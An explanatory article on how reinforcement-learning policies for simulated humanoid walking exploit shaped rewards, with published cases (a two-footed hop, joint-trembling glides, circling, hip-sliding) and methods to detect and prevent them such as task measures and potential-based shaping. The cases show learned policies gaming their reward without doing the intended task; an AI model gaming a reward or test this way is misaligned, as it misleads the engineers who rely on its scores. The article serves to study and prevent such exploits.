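# Reward-shaping exploits in simulated humanoid walking, and how to detect them early

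## How a simulated humanoid learns to walk, and what counts as an exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Robotics researchers use it to make humanoid robots walk. They usually train the program in a physics simulator, where falls don't damage hardware and thousands of copies of the robot can practise in parallel, and then load it onto the physical robot.

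The hard part is turning "walk at the speed I command, on two feet, without falling" into a formula based on positions, speeds and forces. Engineers generally write a sum of many terms, some for the walk itself and some to guide learning or style, and the algorithm then searches for any motion that makes the sum large. That motion is often a walk, but it can also be a two-footed hop or a fast tremble of the joints that slides the robot along the floor.

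### The training loop

The program is a neural network that roboticists call the policy. *Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole loop for the Booster T1, a small humanoid. Fifty times a second, the policy receives an observation of 47 numbers: the commanded velocity (forward, sideways and turning), the direction of gravity relative to the torso, the torso's rate of rotation, the angle and speed of twelve joints, the policy's previous output, and a clock signal that marks the phase of the stride.

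The policy returns twelve numbers, one per joint, and each shifts that joint's target angle away from a default pose. A simple controller at the joint then computes the torque:

τ = k₁(q\* − q) − k₂q̇

Here q\* is the target angle, q the actual angle, q̇ the joint's speed, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed gains. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target and a damper slowed it down. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that the joint never reaches its target during the motion, so moving the target is a way of choosing the torque. A policy can therefore shake a joint just by alternating between two outputs.

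The simulator now advances the physics by a fraction of a second. The joint controller runs faster than the policy; in *Humanoid-Gym* (Gu, Wang and Chen, 2024), the controller runs at 1,000 steps a second and the policy at 100. The code computes the reward from the robot's new state, the policy receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, an episode lasts at most 30 seconds. It ends early if the torso drops too low or moves too fast, and the robot then restarts without earning any more reward from that episode. Losing that reward discourages falling, even when there is no explicit penalty for it.

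After a short stretch of such experience, the algorithm updates the network. The most popular algorithm for legged robots is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During training, random noise is added to the policy's outputs, so each robot keeps trying small variations. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward from each state. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight in that total by a factor that is often 0.99, so at 100 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The advantage A of an action is how much the outcome exceeded the critic's prediction.

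PPO raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers it for the others, but only a little at a time. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithm maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is commonly 0.2. For a good action the expression stops growing once the action has become 20% more likely, and for a bad one it stops improving once the action has become 20% less likely. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, this removes the incentive to push ρ outside the range, and so prevents excessively large updates. The limit starts again from the new policy at each iteration, though. Ten updates that each reach it make an action about six times as likely.

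The reward is the only part of this procedure that conveys the engineer's intention to the network. Nothing in the procedure refers to walking itself, so any motion that scores well becomes more frequent, regardless of how it looks on video.

### The terms of the reward

Nearly every walking reward is a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, computed afresh at every step. The tracking term pays for matching the commanded velocity:

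exp(−‖c − v‖² / s²)

where c is the commanded velocity, v the actual one, and s sets how fast the payment falls off with error. A perfect match earns 1. With s = 0.5 m/s, a common choice, an error of 0.2 m/s still earns 0.85, an error of 0.5 m/s earns 0.37, and an error of 1 m/s earns 0.02. Engineers like this shape because it is bounded, which keeps training stable. It has two awkward properties all the same. Near the top it is almost flat, so small errors cost next to nothing. Far from the top it is almost flat as well: a robot that stands still under a command of 1 m/s earns 0.02, and one that has managed to shuffle at 0.1 m/s earns 0.04, which is a faint signal for a beginner.

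Every other term added to guide learning or style is a shaping term. The table gives a typical set, with weights from Wang and colleagues. The foot air time formula comes from *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024), a study using Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics.

| Term | Formula at each step | Purpose | Weight |
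|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−‖c − v‖² / s²) | Follow the commanded speed and direction | 1.0 each for forward and sideways |
| Turn tracking | The same, with turning rates | Follow the commanded turn | 0.5 |
| Survival | 1 until the episode ends | Stay up | 0.025 |
| Torso tilt | ‖g‖², the sideways part of gravity in the torso's frame | Keep the torso upright | −5 |
| Torso height | (h\* − h)² | Prevent crouching | −20 |
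| Foot air time | (time in the air − 0.4 s), at touchdown only | Lengthen the steps | Absent |
| Torque | ‖τ‖² | Save energy and spare the motors | −0.0002 |
| Action change | ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | Prevent jerky commands | −1.0 |

A term's weight alone is a poor guide to its effect on the total reward, because the quantities being weighted differ so much in size. Twelve joints that each produce 20 newton-metres give a summed squared torque of 4,800, which a weight of 0.0002 turns into a penalty of 0.96, about as large as the reward for perfect forward tracking. How often a term applies also matters. In the reward used by van Marum and colleagues, air time has a weight of 1.0 and each direction of velocity tracking has 0.15, because the air-time term applies only at the instant a foot lands. Landing after 0.6 seconds in the air adds 0.2 to the reward, while landing after 0.25 seconds subtracts 0.15.

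Terms with the same name can also reward different things. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), an open-source training framework, clips the air time reward at both ends, so short steps aren't penalized and a very long time in the air gets no more reward than a moderately long one. Differences in posture terms matter more. Wang and colleagues subtract reward for a tilted or low torso, so a robot with perfect posture gets zero from those terms. *SSR* (2026), a system for humanoid walking on difficult ground, instead rewards an upright torso, a steady torso and the right height, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. A robot that stands perfectly still gets all 1.15 of that reward at every time step, compared with a maximum of 1.0 for matching the commanded speed.

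Shaping terms can outweigh the tracking term even in a reward that works. The largest positive weight in the *Booster Gym* reward is 3.0, for having a foot off the ground when it should be swinging, and the policy trained on that reward walks on the real T1. The risk from a large shaping term therefore depends on whether the robot can collect it without walking. A jitter bonus, which rewards joint motion so that the robot does not simply stand still, is an obvious candidate for exploitation because shaking in place also moves the joints.

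If the penalties at every step outweigh the rewards, the best strategy is to fall over at once, because that ends the episode and stops the penalties. Wang and colleagues therefore never let the total reward for a step go below zero, and Zakka and colleagues do the same. As a side effect, once the total has reached zero, further torque or jerkiness goes unpenalized.

Walking rewards have traditionally had 20 or more terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) use fewer than ten, adding terms only when they find them necessary. They do this mostly to make tuning easier, but a shorter list also leaves fewer terms whose reward the policy can collect separately. Even a short list doesn't guarantee a walking gait, though. When van Marum and colleagues trained Digit with only three reward components, for velocity, heading and torso orientation,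 the robot moved by jumping with both feet.

### Hundreds of hours in half an hour

The current approach goes back to *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues ran the physics, the reward and the learning on a single graphics processor, avoiding the slow copying of data between processors. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground, including stairs, in under twenty. Earlier learned controllers for four-legged robots on difficult ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train.

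The speed comes from parallel environments, thousands of simulated robots that supply experience to one policy at the same time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) used them to compare reward-shaping methods on the MIT Humanoid. It simulated 4,096 robots for 24 steps each per iteration, so each policy update used 98,304 samples. At 100 control steps a second, a run of 1,000 iterations comes to about 273 hours of simulated running. Training converged in around 30 minutes on an RTX 3060, an ordinary gaming card.

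Training times for humanoids have kept falling. Zakka and colleagues used PPO and two RTX 4090 cards to train the Unitree G1, a widely used research humanoid, on flat ground in under 30 minutes. Seo and colleagues needed 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, on a mix of flat and rough ground, using algorithms that reuse old experience, which PPO discards. *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) reports the fastest result. Its G1 reaches the velocity-tracking target on rough terrain after 0.77 minutes on four H100 data-centre processors, or 2.5 minutes on one, excluding start-up and compilation. The method learns a model of the robot's dynamics and improves the policy inside that model instead of using PPO. It still optimises a hand-written sum of reward terms, so a badly chosen term could also harm this policy, and do so sooner.

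If an engineer checks a run like that of Jeon and colleagues by watching a short video every ten minutes, the policy goes through about 330 updates and 91 hours of simulated experience between videos. In that time, a motion that earns reward without walking can appear, spread to all 4,096 robots and become established before anyone sees it. The total reward curve, which most people watch between videos, rises while this happens.

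Fast training also helps the engineer. Zakka and colleagues defend it because reinforcement learning finds policies that obtain reward but often behave in unexpected ways, so the designer has to rewrite the reward and retrain many times. A spoiled half-hour run does little harm unless nobody recognises it as spoiled and it becomes the starting point for training on rougher terrain or for tests on hardware. Even when the engineer notices the problem, a quick rerun doesn't show which of fifteen reward terms was at fault.

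### Exploit and task measure

Recognising such a run requires a task measure, which is a quantity that shows whether the robot walks as commanded and that never enters the reward. For walking, a good one is the distance covered at the commanded speed, on alternating feet, without a fall. *ROOT* (2026), a system that generates rewards automatically, computes its task metrics from the simulator's state, independently of the reward under test. For the trotting and pacing of a four-legged robot, it multiplies scores for survival, velocity tracking, foot contacts and smoothness, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole measure zero. On hardware, van Marum and colleagues simply commanded 1 m/s for ten seconds and measured by hand how far the robot had gone.

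The average of the tracking term is a poor substitute for a task measure. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with a tracking term that still gave a reward of 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 m/s, and the policy crept forward whenever the command was to stand still. These results come from one robot and one training seed, but the 0.85 follows from the formula and holds for any tracking term with the same formula and value of s.

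Many training set-ups have a curriculum as well as a reward. The curriculum is a rule that makes the task harder once the robot does well. Rudin and colleagues, for instance, send a robot back to easier ground if it covered less than half the distance its command required. Bora argues that training optimises against such a rule just as it does against the reward, because the rule decides which policies move on. Bora proposes a stricter rule that also checks the outcome at the feet. If the argument is right, a distance measure that already runs the curriculum is a less independent check than one the engineer uses only for evaluation.

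An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the reward's terms but poorly on the task measure. This definition follows Bora's account of a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for a physical target. The two diverge when the proxy indicates success but the target is absent. Three other kinds of disappointing behaviour are easy to confuse with exploits, and each needs a different remedy.

A policy that has not yet learned to walk has a poor task measure and a low reward, whereas an exploit has a poor task measure and a high reward. At the start of Bora's training, 94% of episodes ended in a fall. The best way to judge whether a reward is high is to compare it with what a decent walk would earn under the same weights. The raw reward curve can mislead in both directions because conditions change during a run. Rudin and colleagues switched off their curriculum before comparing total rewards,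 since a better policy moves on to harder ground and earns less there. In Bohlinger and Peters's tests, a PPO policy tracked the velocity target most closely after about 11 minutes, then got worse once the curriculum had raised the penalty weights.

A robot that stands still halfway through training is hard to classify. If walking would earn far more under the same reward weights, the search has stalled, and more exploration may help. If standing earns as much as walking, further training will only improve how well the robot stands, and the reward has to change.

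A gait can be ugly and still do the task. The policies of Rudin and colleagues always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or an odd body height until the researchers tuned the reward weights. On the Digit robot, the learned controllers of van Marum and colleagues stomped loudly and used at least 33 joules per metre more than the manufacturer's own controller. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s, they walked at 1.04 and 1.13 m/s, while the manufacturer's controller reached only 0.74 m/s. An engineer may well want to make such a gait quieter and easier on the motors, but the robot follows its commands and does well on the task measure.

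Whether Digit's hop counts as an exploit depends on how the measure is worded. The hop succeeds if the measure covers only distance and speed, and van Marum and colleagues grant that it satisfies the commands. It becomes an exploit of the command-following terms once the measure also requires alternating feet. Both verdicts are valid, but the measure has to be chosen before training, because someone who writes it after watching the video will tend to write one that the video passes.

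The last kind is a walk that fails only on the real robot. The controller that reached 1.13 m/s on hardware stayed slightly below 1 m/s in simulation, so its rollouts, the recorded stretches of simulated behaviour under one policy, would have passed a speed check. The fault comes from the difference between the simulator and the world, and no audit of the reward would have found it. By contrast, Ha and colleagues describe a fault that is visible in simulation. Policies for a simulated humanoid, a standard test model with a reward for moving forward, often flip the joints back and forth at high frequency, and the body glides ahead. That motion would also fail on hardware, but the simulated rollouts already show the robot covering ground without taking steps.

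## What exploited walking rewards have produced

Roboticists seldom publish failed rewards. Most recorded cases take up a sentence or two in a paper about the replacement reward, with no measurements or count of training runs. These cases show which behaviours occur and what engineers changed in response, but give little indication of how often either happens.

### Speed without a gait

The best-described case is Digit's two-footed hop. Van Marum and colleagues took reward terms from earlier work on legged robots, added them step by step, and examined the resulting policies. The hop appeared with the first three terms, which covered velocity, heading and torso orientation. None of these depends on the feet, so a hop earns the same reward as a walk with the same velocity, heading and torso orientation.

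Any one of five changes was enough to get a walk instead:

- a reward for keeping the torso at a constant height;
- a clock-based reward, which pays when each foot is on the ground or in the air at the right phase of a repeating signal;
- a different amount of exploration noise in the policy's outputs;
- a reward for transitions in foot contact;
- a reward for having a single foot on the ground.

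Unlike the other fixes, changing the exploration noise leaves the reward alone. If that was enough to stop the hopping, the hop probably earned no more than a walk would have, and the search reached it first. A second case points the same way. *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards*, a 2024 paper on a simulated humanoid with an energy-saving reward, found that the policy learned to jump repeatedly with both feet if every episode began with both feet on the ground. Starting each episode with the left or right leg already lifted, chosen at random, produced a walk. The paper speculates that early in training, a random two-legged jump is more likely than a random lift of one leg. Searching that reward for a term that gave jumping too much credit might therefore turn up nothing.

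Van Marum and colleagues chose the single-foot reward because it worked most reliably, constrained the gait least and needed no tuning. Its weight in their final reward is 0.1, compared with a combined 0.6 for the velocity and orientation terms. A term this small can determine whether the policy hops or walks if the two gaits would otherwise receive equal reward.

The robot receives the reward at each time step when exactly one foot touches the ground. A walking robot briefly has both feet down as it shifts its weight between legs, so the rule includes a grace period. The robot still receives the reward if exactly one foot was touching the ground at any moment in the last 0.2 seconds, which is ten control steps on Digit. A clean two-footed hop does not receive this reward because it alternates between two feet down and none.

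When the command is to stand, the robot gets the reward whatever its feet are doing. Rewarding two feet on the ground instead would penalise the step that saves the robot after a push. It would also encourage the robot to stop in the nearest stance rather than the most stable one. The clock-based reward has a similar drawback, because it rewards keeping the feet still when the robot may have to move them quickly. It also needs a rule for the clock while the robot stands.

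The grace period could let a policy earn the reward by hopping. If the feet landed one control step apart, a two-footed hop would include a moment of single contact and earn the reward for the next 0.2 seconds. Hopping on one leg would also earn it, because the term depends only on how many feet are on the ground, not on whether they alternate. Van Marum and colleagues report neither behaviour, and their policy walked on the real Digit. Someone who copies the term to another robot should still count alternating steps separately.

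Ha and colleagues describe a humanoid that glides, a cruder result of rewarding speed. The model comes with MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and the policy's outputs resemble bang-bang control, in which a controller jumps between extremes. This is possible because simulated motors deliver whatever torque the policy commands, however fast it changes, while real motors respond more slowly and less accurately. The paper is a survey and doesn't describe a particular run, so it gives no weights or measured speed for this case.

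They penalize joint acceleration to reduce jittery motion in general. The penalty suits this fault because a fast tremble produces high acceleration even when the joint moves very little. A joint that swings by an angle θ to either side f times a second reaches a peak acceleration of (2πf)²θ. A tremble of 0.05 radians at 20 cycles a second therefore peaks at about 790 rad/s², while a leg swing of 0.3 radians once a second peaks at about 12. The tremble incurs about 67 times the penalty, or more than 4,000 times if the term squares the acceleration.

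Speed rewards do not always produce results this bad. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) trained a MuJoCo humanoid on forward velocity alone, as a baseline for its own method, at target speeds of 1 and 4 m/s. The baseline strode on two feet at both speeds, though its gait was asymmetric and it barely lifted its feet. It was trained with a different learning algorithm from the one van Marum and colleagues used, which may explain some of the difference in results.

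A velocity term can also reward walking in circles. osrbot's *Design Notes*, the documentation of a small open-source walking project, describe a policy that did this while seeming to move forward. The reward measured forward velocity in the robot's own frame, meaning its speed in whatever direction it faced. A robot that moves at 1 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second follows a circle with a radius of 1 metre and returns to its starting point every 6.3 seconds, yet it matches a forward command of 1 m/s throughout.

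The project added a penalty on turning and strengthened the one on sideways motion. The weights are now 0.5 for turning and 0.3 for sideways motion, compared with 4.8 for tracking the forward speed. As with the small foot-contact term on Digit, small penalties can work because walking straight also earns the tracking reward but avoids the penalties. The notes include no measurements from before or after the change. The fault would be obvious in a plot of the robot's position but not in its average forward speed.

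### Progress without feet

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, includes one from Sumeet Batra's team. The team removed the cutoff that ends an episode when the torso of a standard simulated humanoid drops too low. The humanoid then fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, "kind of like it's gliding on the ground".

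In this case, Batra's algorithm rewards new behaviour and collects as many different gaits as it can, rather than searching for the best walk. It sorts gaits by the share of time each foot spends on the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The team had assumed that values near 0 were impossible, but the hip-slide produced them for both feet. The hip-slide was therefore a success for this search, although the case often sounds like a walking reward gone wrong.

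No shaping term rewarded the slide. The robot could slide because the cutoff was missing, and restoring it would prevent this by ending the episode as the robot went down. Dharna and colleagues therefore classify the case as a weakness in the environment, separate from their cases of faulty rewards. They compare it with an earlier search for varied gaits, in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved without putting its feet on the ground. Neither case shows whether an ordinary speed reward would produce the same behavior.

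The cutoff also makes it easier for the algorithm to identify good steps, which complicates removing it. Suppose a robot walks well for ten seconds, falls, and thrashes on the floor until the episode ends. The penalties for wasted energy count against the good steps before the fall, making them harder to identify as good. Ending the episode at the fall prevents this, but it also hides any useful movement close to the ground, which is why Batra tried training without the cutoff.

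*HiLo* (2025), a system that trains a humanoid to follow recorded human motion, is a second example of what a cutoff prevents. Without early termination, the robot tended to drive its motors to the ends of their range. The system rewarded imitation, and its reward had little in common with Batra's, so cutoffs matter well beyond searches for variety. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) lists termination rules, starting positions, control frequency and torque limits among the choices that strongly affect whether and how a simulated body learns to move. Engineers often copy all of these from an earlier project, and none of them appears in a list of reward terms.

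Another option is to let the episode continue and penalize the unwanted contact. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) did this for a four-legged robot whose earlier policies scraped their calves along the ground when walking backwards. Penalties on thigh and calf contact stopped the scraping and made the robot more stable. Earlier policies had also hit the joint limits for single time steps, so the project added a large penalty for that too. Such brief faults are easy to miss on video but can still matter for a real joint.

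### Terms that pay for the feet

The natural response to a hopping or sliding gait is to reward the foot motion the designer wants. Menlo's documentation for the Asimov humanoid, *reinforcement learning reward design*, includes an air-time reward to discourage shuffling and a penalty on ground forces above about 350 newtons to discourage stomping. Ha and colleagues recommend the same two terms, but describe the first as a way to prevent foot-dragging. These terms show what designers want to prevent, but they are weak evidence that a particular robot ever shuffled or stomped, because projects copy them from one another along with the code.

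Better evidence comes from projects that trained with and without a given reward term. When van Marum and colleagues left out the air-time term, Digit tended to step too often. They suspect that training easily gets stuck on rapid stepping. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) compared a humanoid's full reward with versions missing either the foot-height term or the stumbling penalty. With the full reward, a step took about 12 control ticks, or 0.24 seconds, and the foot landed gently. Removing either term led to faster steps and spikes in impact force that could damage the hardware, even though the robot was also learning to imitate reference motion.

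Those faults appeared because a foot term was missing. Cases where the robot misbehaved despite having foot terms are rarer. The osrbot project rewarded foot air time and alternating hip movement, and its policy only made corrections to a pre-programmed stepping pattern, but the robot still limped. One leg dominated the gait, and the swinging leg barely lifted.

The developers raised the weights on air time and hip alternation, added a penalty for differences between the knees, and enlarged the pre-programmed motion. Because they report these changes together, it is unclear which one fixed the limp. It is also unclear whether the limp was an exploit. The robot may have been earning the reward from the foot terms with one good leg, or those terms may have been too small to affect its gait.

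A robot can exploit an air-time reward by jumping, which puts both feet in the air. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation*, Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with both an air-time reward and a "no fly" reward for having exactly one foot on the ground. They write that the two rewards counteract each other, so the robot lifts its feet higher without jumping. They do not describe a run in which the robot jumped, so the "no fly" reward, too, may be a precaution.

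A robot can also collect air time by holding one foot up. The table lists four published versions of the air-time term and the reward each would give a robot standing on one leg, calculated from the formula alone.

| Reward | What the air-time term pays | What standing on one leg collects |
|---|---|---|
| van Marum and colleagues | Time in the air minus 0.4 s, once, at touchdown | Nothing until the foot lands, then one large payment |
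| Chaikovskaya and colleagues | Each foot's time in the air while it is off the ground | A payment that grows for as long as the foot stays up |
| *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) | With one foot down, the shorter of its contact time and the other foot's air time, up to 0.4 s | 0.4 at every step, against an average of 0.2 for a walk with 0.4-second swings |
| *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) | The shortest of the current air time, the previous swing's air time and 0.75 s | The previous swing's air time at every step, twice the average for a walk with equal swings |

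The last two formulas give twice as much reward for holding the pose as for walking, because a walking robot's timer restarts with every step. The formula in the 2024 terrain paper accounts for the previous swing, so the robot no longer gains by following a short step with a long one, but it still gets reward for keeping a foot in the air. The same paper's reward has a separate term for the left and right feet spending equal time in front, and a frozen pose would score badly on that term.

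The velocity term gives further protection. In the Touch Dreaming reward it has a weight of 1.0, and a robot that stands on one leg under a fast command loses nearly all of it. The protection is weaker at slow commands. The air-time term switches on once the commanded motion exceeds 0.1, and at 0.15 m/s a robot that stays put still collects about 91% of a tracking term with the common width of 0.5 m/s. A humanoid would therefore be most likely to stand on one leg to collect air-time reward when commands are slow. A search of papers and project documentation found no report of a humanoid doing this.

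### Payments against standing still

The same search found no published case of a jitter bonus, either working or exploited. This is weak evidence that there are none, because engineers would be most likely to mention such a failure in an open-source project's issue tracker, and those trackers are hard to search. The effect of a jitter bonus on a walking policy therefore has to be worked out from the reward itself.

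Engineers have faced the problem that a jitter bonus is meant to solve. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trained a robot to cross difficult terrain and found that, with only the usual exponential tracking term, it stayed timid and never crossed. A common fix is to reward getting closer to a goal, but this robot could not measure its own position, so the project added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the commanded speed. The osrbot reward penalizes standing still under a command to move, with a weight of 4.6.

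Both fixes depend on whole-body movement. A robot that trembles in place earns little or no speed bonus when the commanded speed is high. A jitter bonus is not tied to the command in this way.

*PhySA* (2026) comes closest to testing whether rough motion can be rewarded. The system uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, to score how a humanoid's gait looks. The scores rise with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with a correlation of 0.66, so a policy could in principle raise its score by moving roughly.

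To find out, the researchers trained "bait" policies on a cosmetic reward for an upright torso and symmetrical arm swing, with no limit on leg jerk. Across three training seeds at each setting, the bait never outscored the full system. However, the bait trained for only 5 million steps, compared with 10 million for the full system, and the researchers accept that a longer run might change the result. The bait reward also did not include the model's score. Training a policy directly on that score would be a harder test, because training would then favor whatever motion the model overrates.

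### Strange gaits that do the job

A gait that nobody planned is not necessarily an exploit. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a humanoid trained with no reward for arm swing and no reference motion for the arms. The robot still swung its arms as people do, right arm forward with left leg. The reward included terms for saving energy, which the paper suggests may be the reason.

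A gait that looks less natural can still recover better from pushes. Chaikovskaya and colleagues trained one policy purely to imitate reference motion and another without imitation. The policy without imitation moved jerkily and crouched, which loaded the knees. It used about 50% more energy per metre than the imitation policy, and 51 viewers gave it a median naturalness rating of 2.3 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the imitation policy. But when the researchers pushed the standing robot, the policy without imitation recovered from 58% of straight pushes, compared with 25% for the imitation policy.

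The most public example came from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, the Tien Kung Omni won the small-group 400-metre final on 23 August 2026 in 45.66 seconds, an average of almost 8.8 m/s. It ran pitched forward, hips rotating from side to side and hands near its face, and viewers compared it to a shy person hiding. Its maker, X-Humanoid, had designed the gait around a human-style arm swing, but this posture emerged during training in simulation.

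Han Gang, a motion control engineer at the company, told the newspaper that fast arm swings put a heavy load on the shoulder joints, which heat up and use more energy, so the robot cannot keep going for the full 400 metres. He said that with the hands held high, the arms carry little load and the legs keep their power. The explanation is plausible, but Han offered it after the race, and the article mentions no comparison with a version that swung its arms normally.

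Even if Han is wrong about the shoulders, the gait is not an exploit. The robot had to run 400 metres quickly, and it did so on a real track, where a simulator quirk could not have helped it. Han does not say whether training rewarded the robot for swinging its arms like a human. If it did, the robot did the opposite of exploiting that shaping term, since it gave up part of the reward and still ran well.

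## Why a learner prefers the shaping term to the walk

A made-up example can show how a jitter bonus would compete with walking. It uses the common tracking formula, but all numbers outside that formula are invented.

### One bonus, two break-even weights

The commanded speed is 1 m/s, and the tracking reward at speed v is exp(−(1 − v)² / 0.25) per step. A jitter bonus of weight w adds 1.0w for shaking on the spot and 0.4w for walking, assuming that shaking moves the joints faster. A fully learned walk at 0.9 m/s then yields 0.961 + 0.4w per step, and shaking yields 0.018 + w. The two are equal when 0.6w = 0.943, or w ≈ 1.57. An engineer who did this calculation would think a weight of 0.5 was safe, since walking yields 1.16 per step and shaking only 0.52.

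A beginner can't walk at 0.9 m/s, though. Suppose an early attempt reaches 0.3 m/s and falls after 50 steps, which is one second at 50 steps a second. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of r at each of n steps is worth r(1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 in total. That comes to 39.5r for 50 steps and 100r for a behaviour that never ends, such as shaking. The attempt and the shaking are worth the same when

39.5(0.141 + 0.4w) = 100(0.018 + w)

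which gives a break-even weight of about 0.044, some 35 times lower than the one for the finished walk. The table shows the discounted totals at four weights.

| Weight of the bonus | Early attempt | Shaking | Finished walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 96.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 11.8 | 100.1 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 116.1 |
| 2.0 | 37.2 | 201.8 | 176.1 |

At the supposedly safe weight of 0.5, shaking earns nearly four times as much reward as the early attempt at walking. The finished walk earns more than twice as much as shaking, but this doesn't affect the first updates, because PPO can only make actions more likely if some robot has tried them, and no robot has walked yet. The weight can therefore steer early learning toward shaking, even if it is harmless by the end.

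The weight also changes how well a beginner must walk to earn more reward than it would by shaking. At 0.1, the 0.3 m/s gait overtakes shaking once it lasts 106 steps instead of 50. At 0.5, even a robot that never falls must exceed about 0.47 m/s. These thresholds somewhat overstate the difficulty, since a policy can improve gradually by creeping forward while it shakes. Above the lower break-even weight, training can settle on shaking, but won't necessarily do so.

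*Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports a real bonus that behaved much like this. It rewarded a simulated walker for bending its knees. The agents quickly got stuck in a permanent bend when the weight was too high and ignored the bonus when it was too low. The researchers removed the bonus. A bonus is useful only if some weight is large enough to change the behaviour but still below the early break-even weight, and some bonuses may have no such weight.

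### Terms that pay on a closed loop

Shaking earns so much reward because the robot can repeat it indefinitely. A joint swings out and back, returning the robot to its starting state, and the robot collects the bonus at every step. If one such loop takes P steps and yields a discounted reward L, repeating it forever yields L/(1 − γᴾ), where γ is the discount factor. This suggests a simple loop test for any reward term, which is to sum the term's reward over a motion that ends exactly where it began, including joint speeds. If the sum is positive, the robot can keep collecting it indefinitely by repeating the motion.

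Klassen's lecture on the theory of shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives a small example without discounting. A bicycle moves along a short row of positions, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. A bicycle that shuttles back and forth for long enough therefore earns more than one that reaches the goal.

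Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. As Klassen recounts, they rewarded driving towards the goal but did not punish driving away, and the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a soccer robot, which can earn more reward by repeatedly touching the ball than by scoring.

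The remedy for the bicycle is to charge 3 for each move away from the goal. A round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general version. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ the amount

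F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy under the new reward is then also best under the old one. There is also a proof that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the environment.

The first half follows from adding up the extra payments over n steps, each discounted to the start. All the terms in the middle cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

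The last term is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so it cannot change their ranking. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero, so shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around a closed loop sum to zero.

If the episode does end, γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and its value depends on where the robot stopped. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the problem with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With a discount of 0.99, entering the first yields 990 and entering the second yields about 110. Removing only the final shaping reward does not help, because the same imbalance can arise one state earlier. Grześ instead sets the potential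 to zero in whatever state ends the trajectory, which cancels the shaping reward the robot has accumulated.

The obvious danger for a walking robot is a potential equal to the distance covered, because without Grześ's correction, a robot that dives forward keeps the reward for the dive. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a related fault in a legged robot that earned its main reward for being at a target when the episode ended. Unless the reward was designed to prevent it, the policy learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would crash a real robot.

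Time limits need different treatment from falls. When an episode runs out of time, Rudin and colleagues add the critic's prediction of future reward, as if the robot had carried on. They found that total reward was 10% to 20% lower without this. A critic trained on the shaped reward predicts a future reward that is lower by Φ(sₙ), which cancels the leftover term. With this method, the potential should be zero after a fall but keep its ordinary value at a time-out, because setting it to zero there too would subtract it twice.

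Rewritten in this form, the constructed jitter bonus would add reward when the joints speed up and subtract the same amount when they slow down. Endless shaking would then be worth about 1.8, plus or minus a constant that walking also receives. The bonus would no longer favour motion for its own sake, so the most it could do is help the robot find the walk sooner. Jeon and colleagues' humanoid experiments test how much of this holds in practice.

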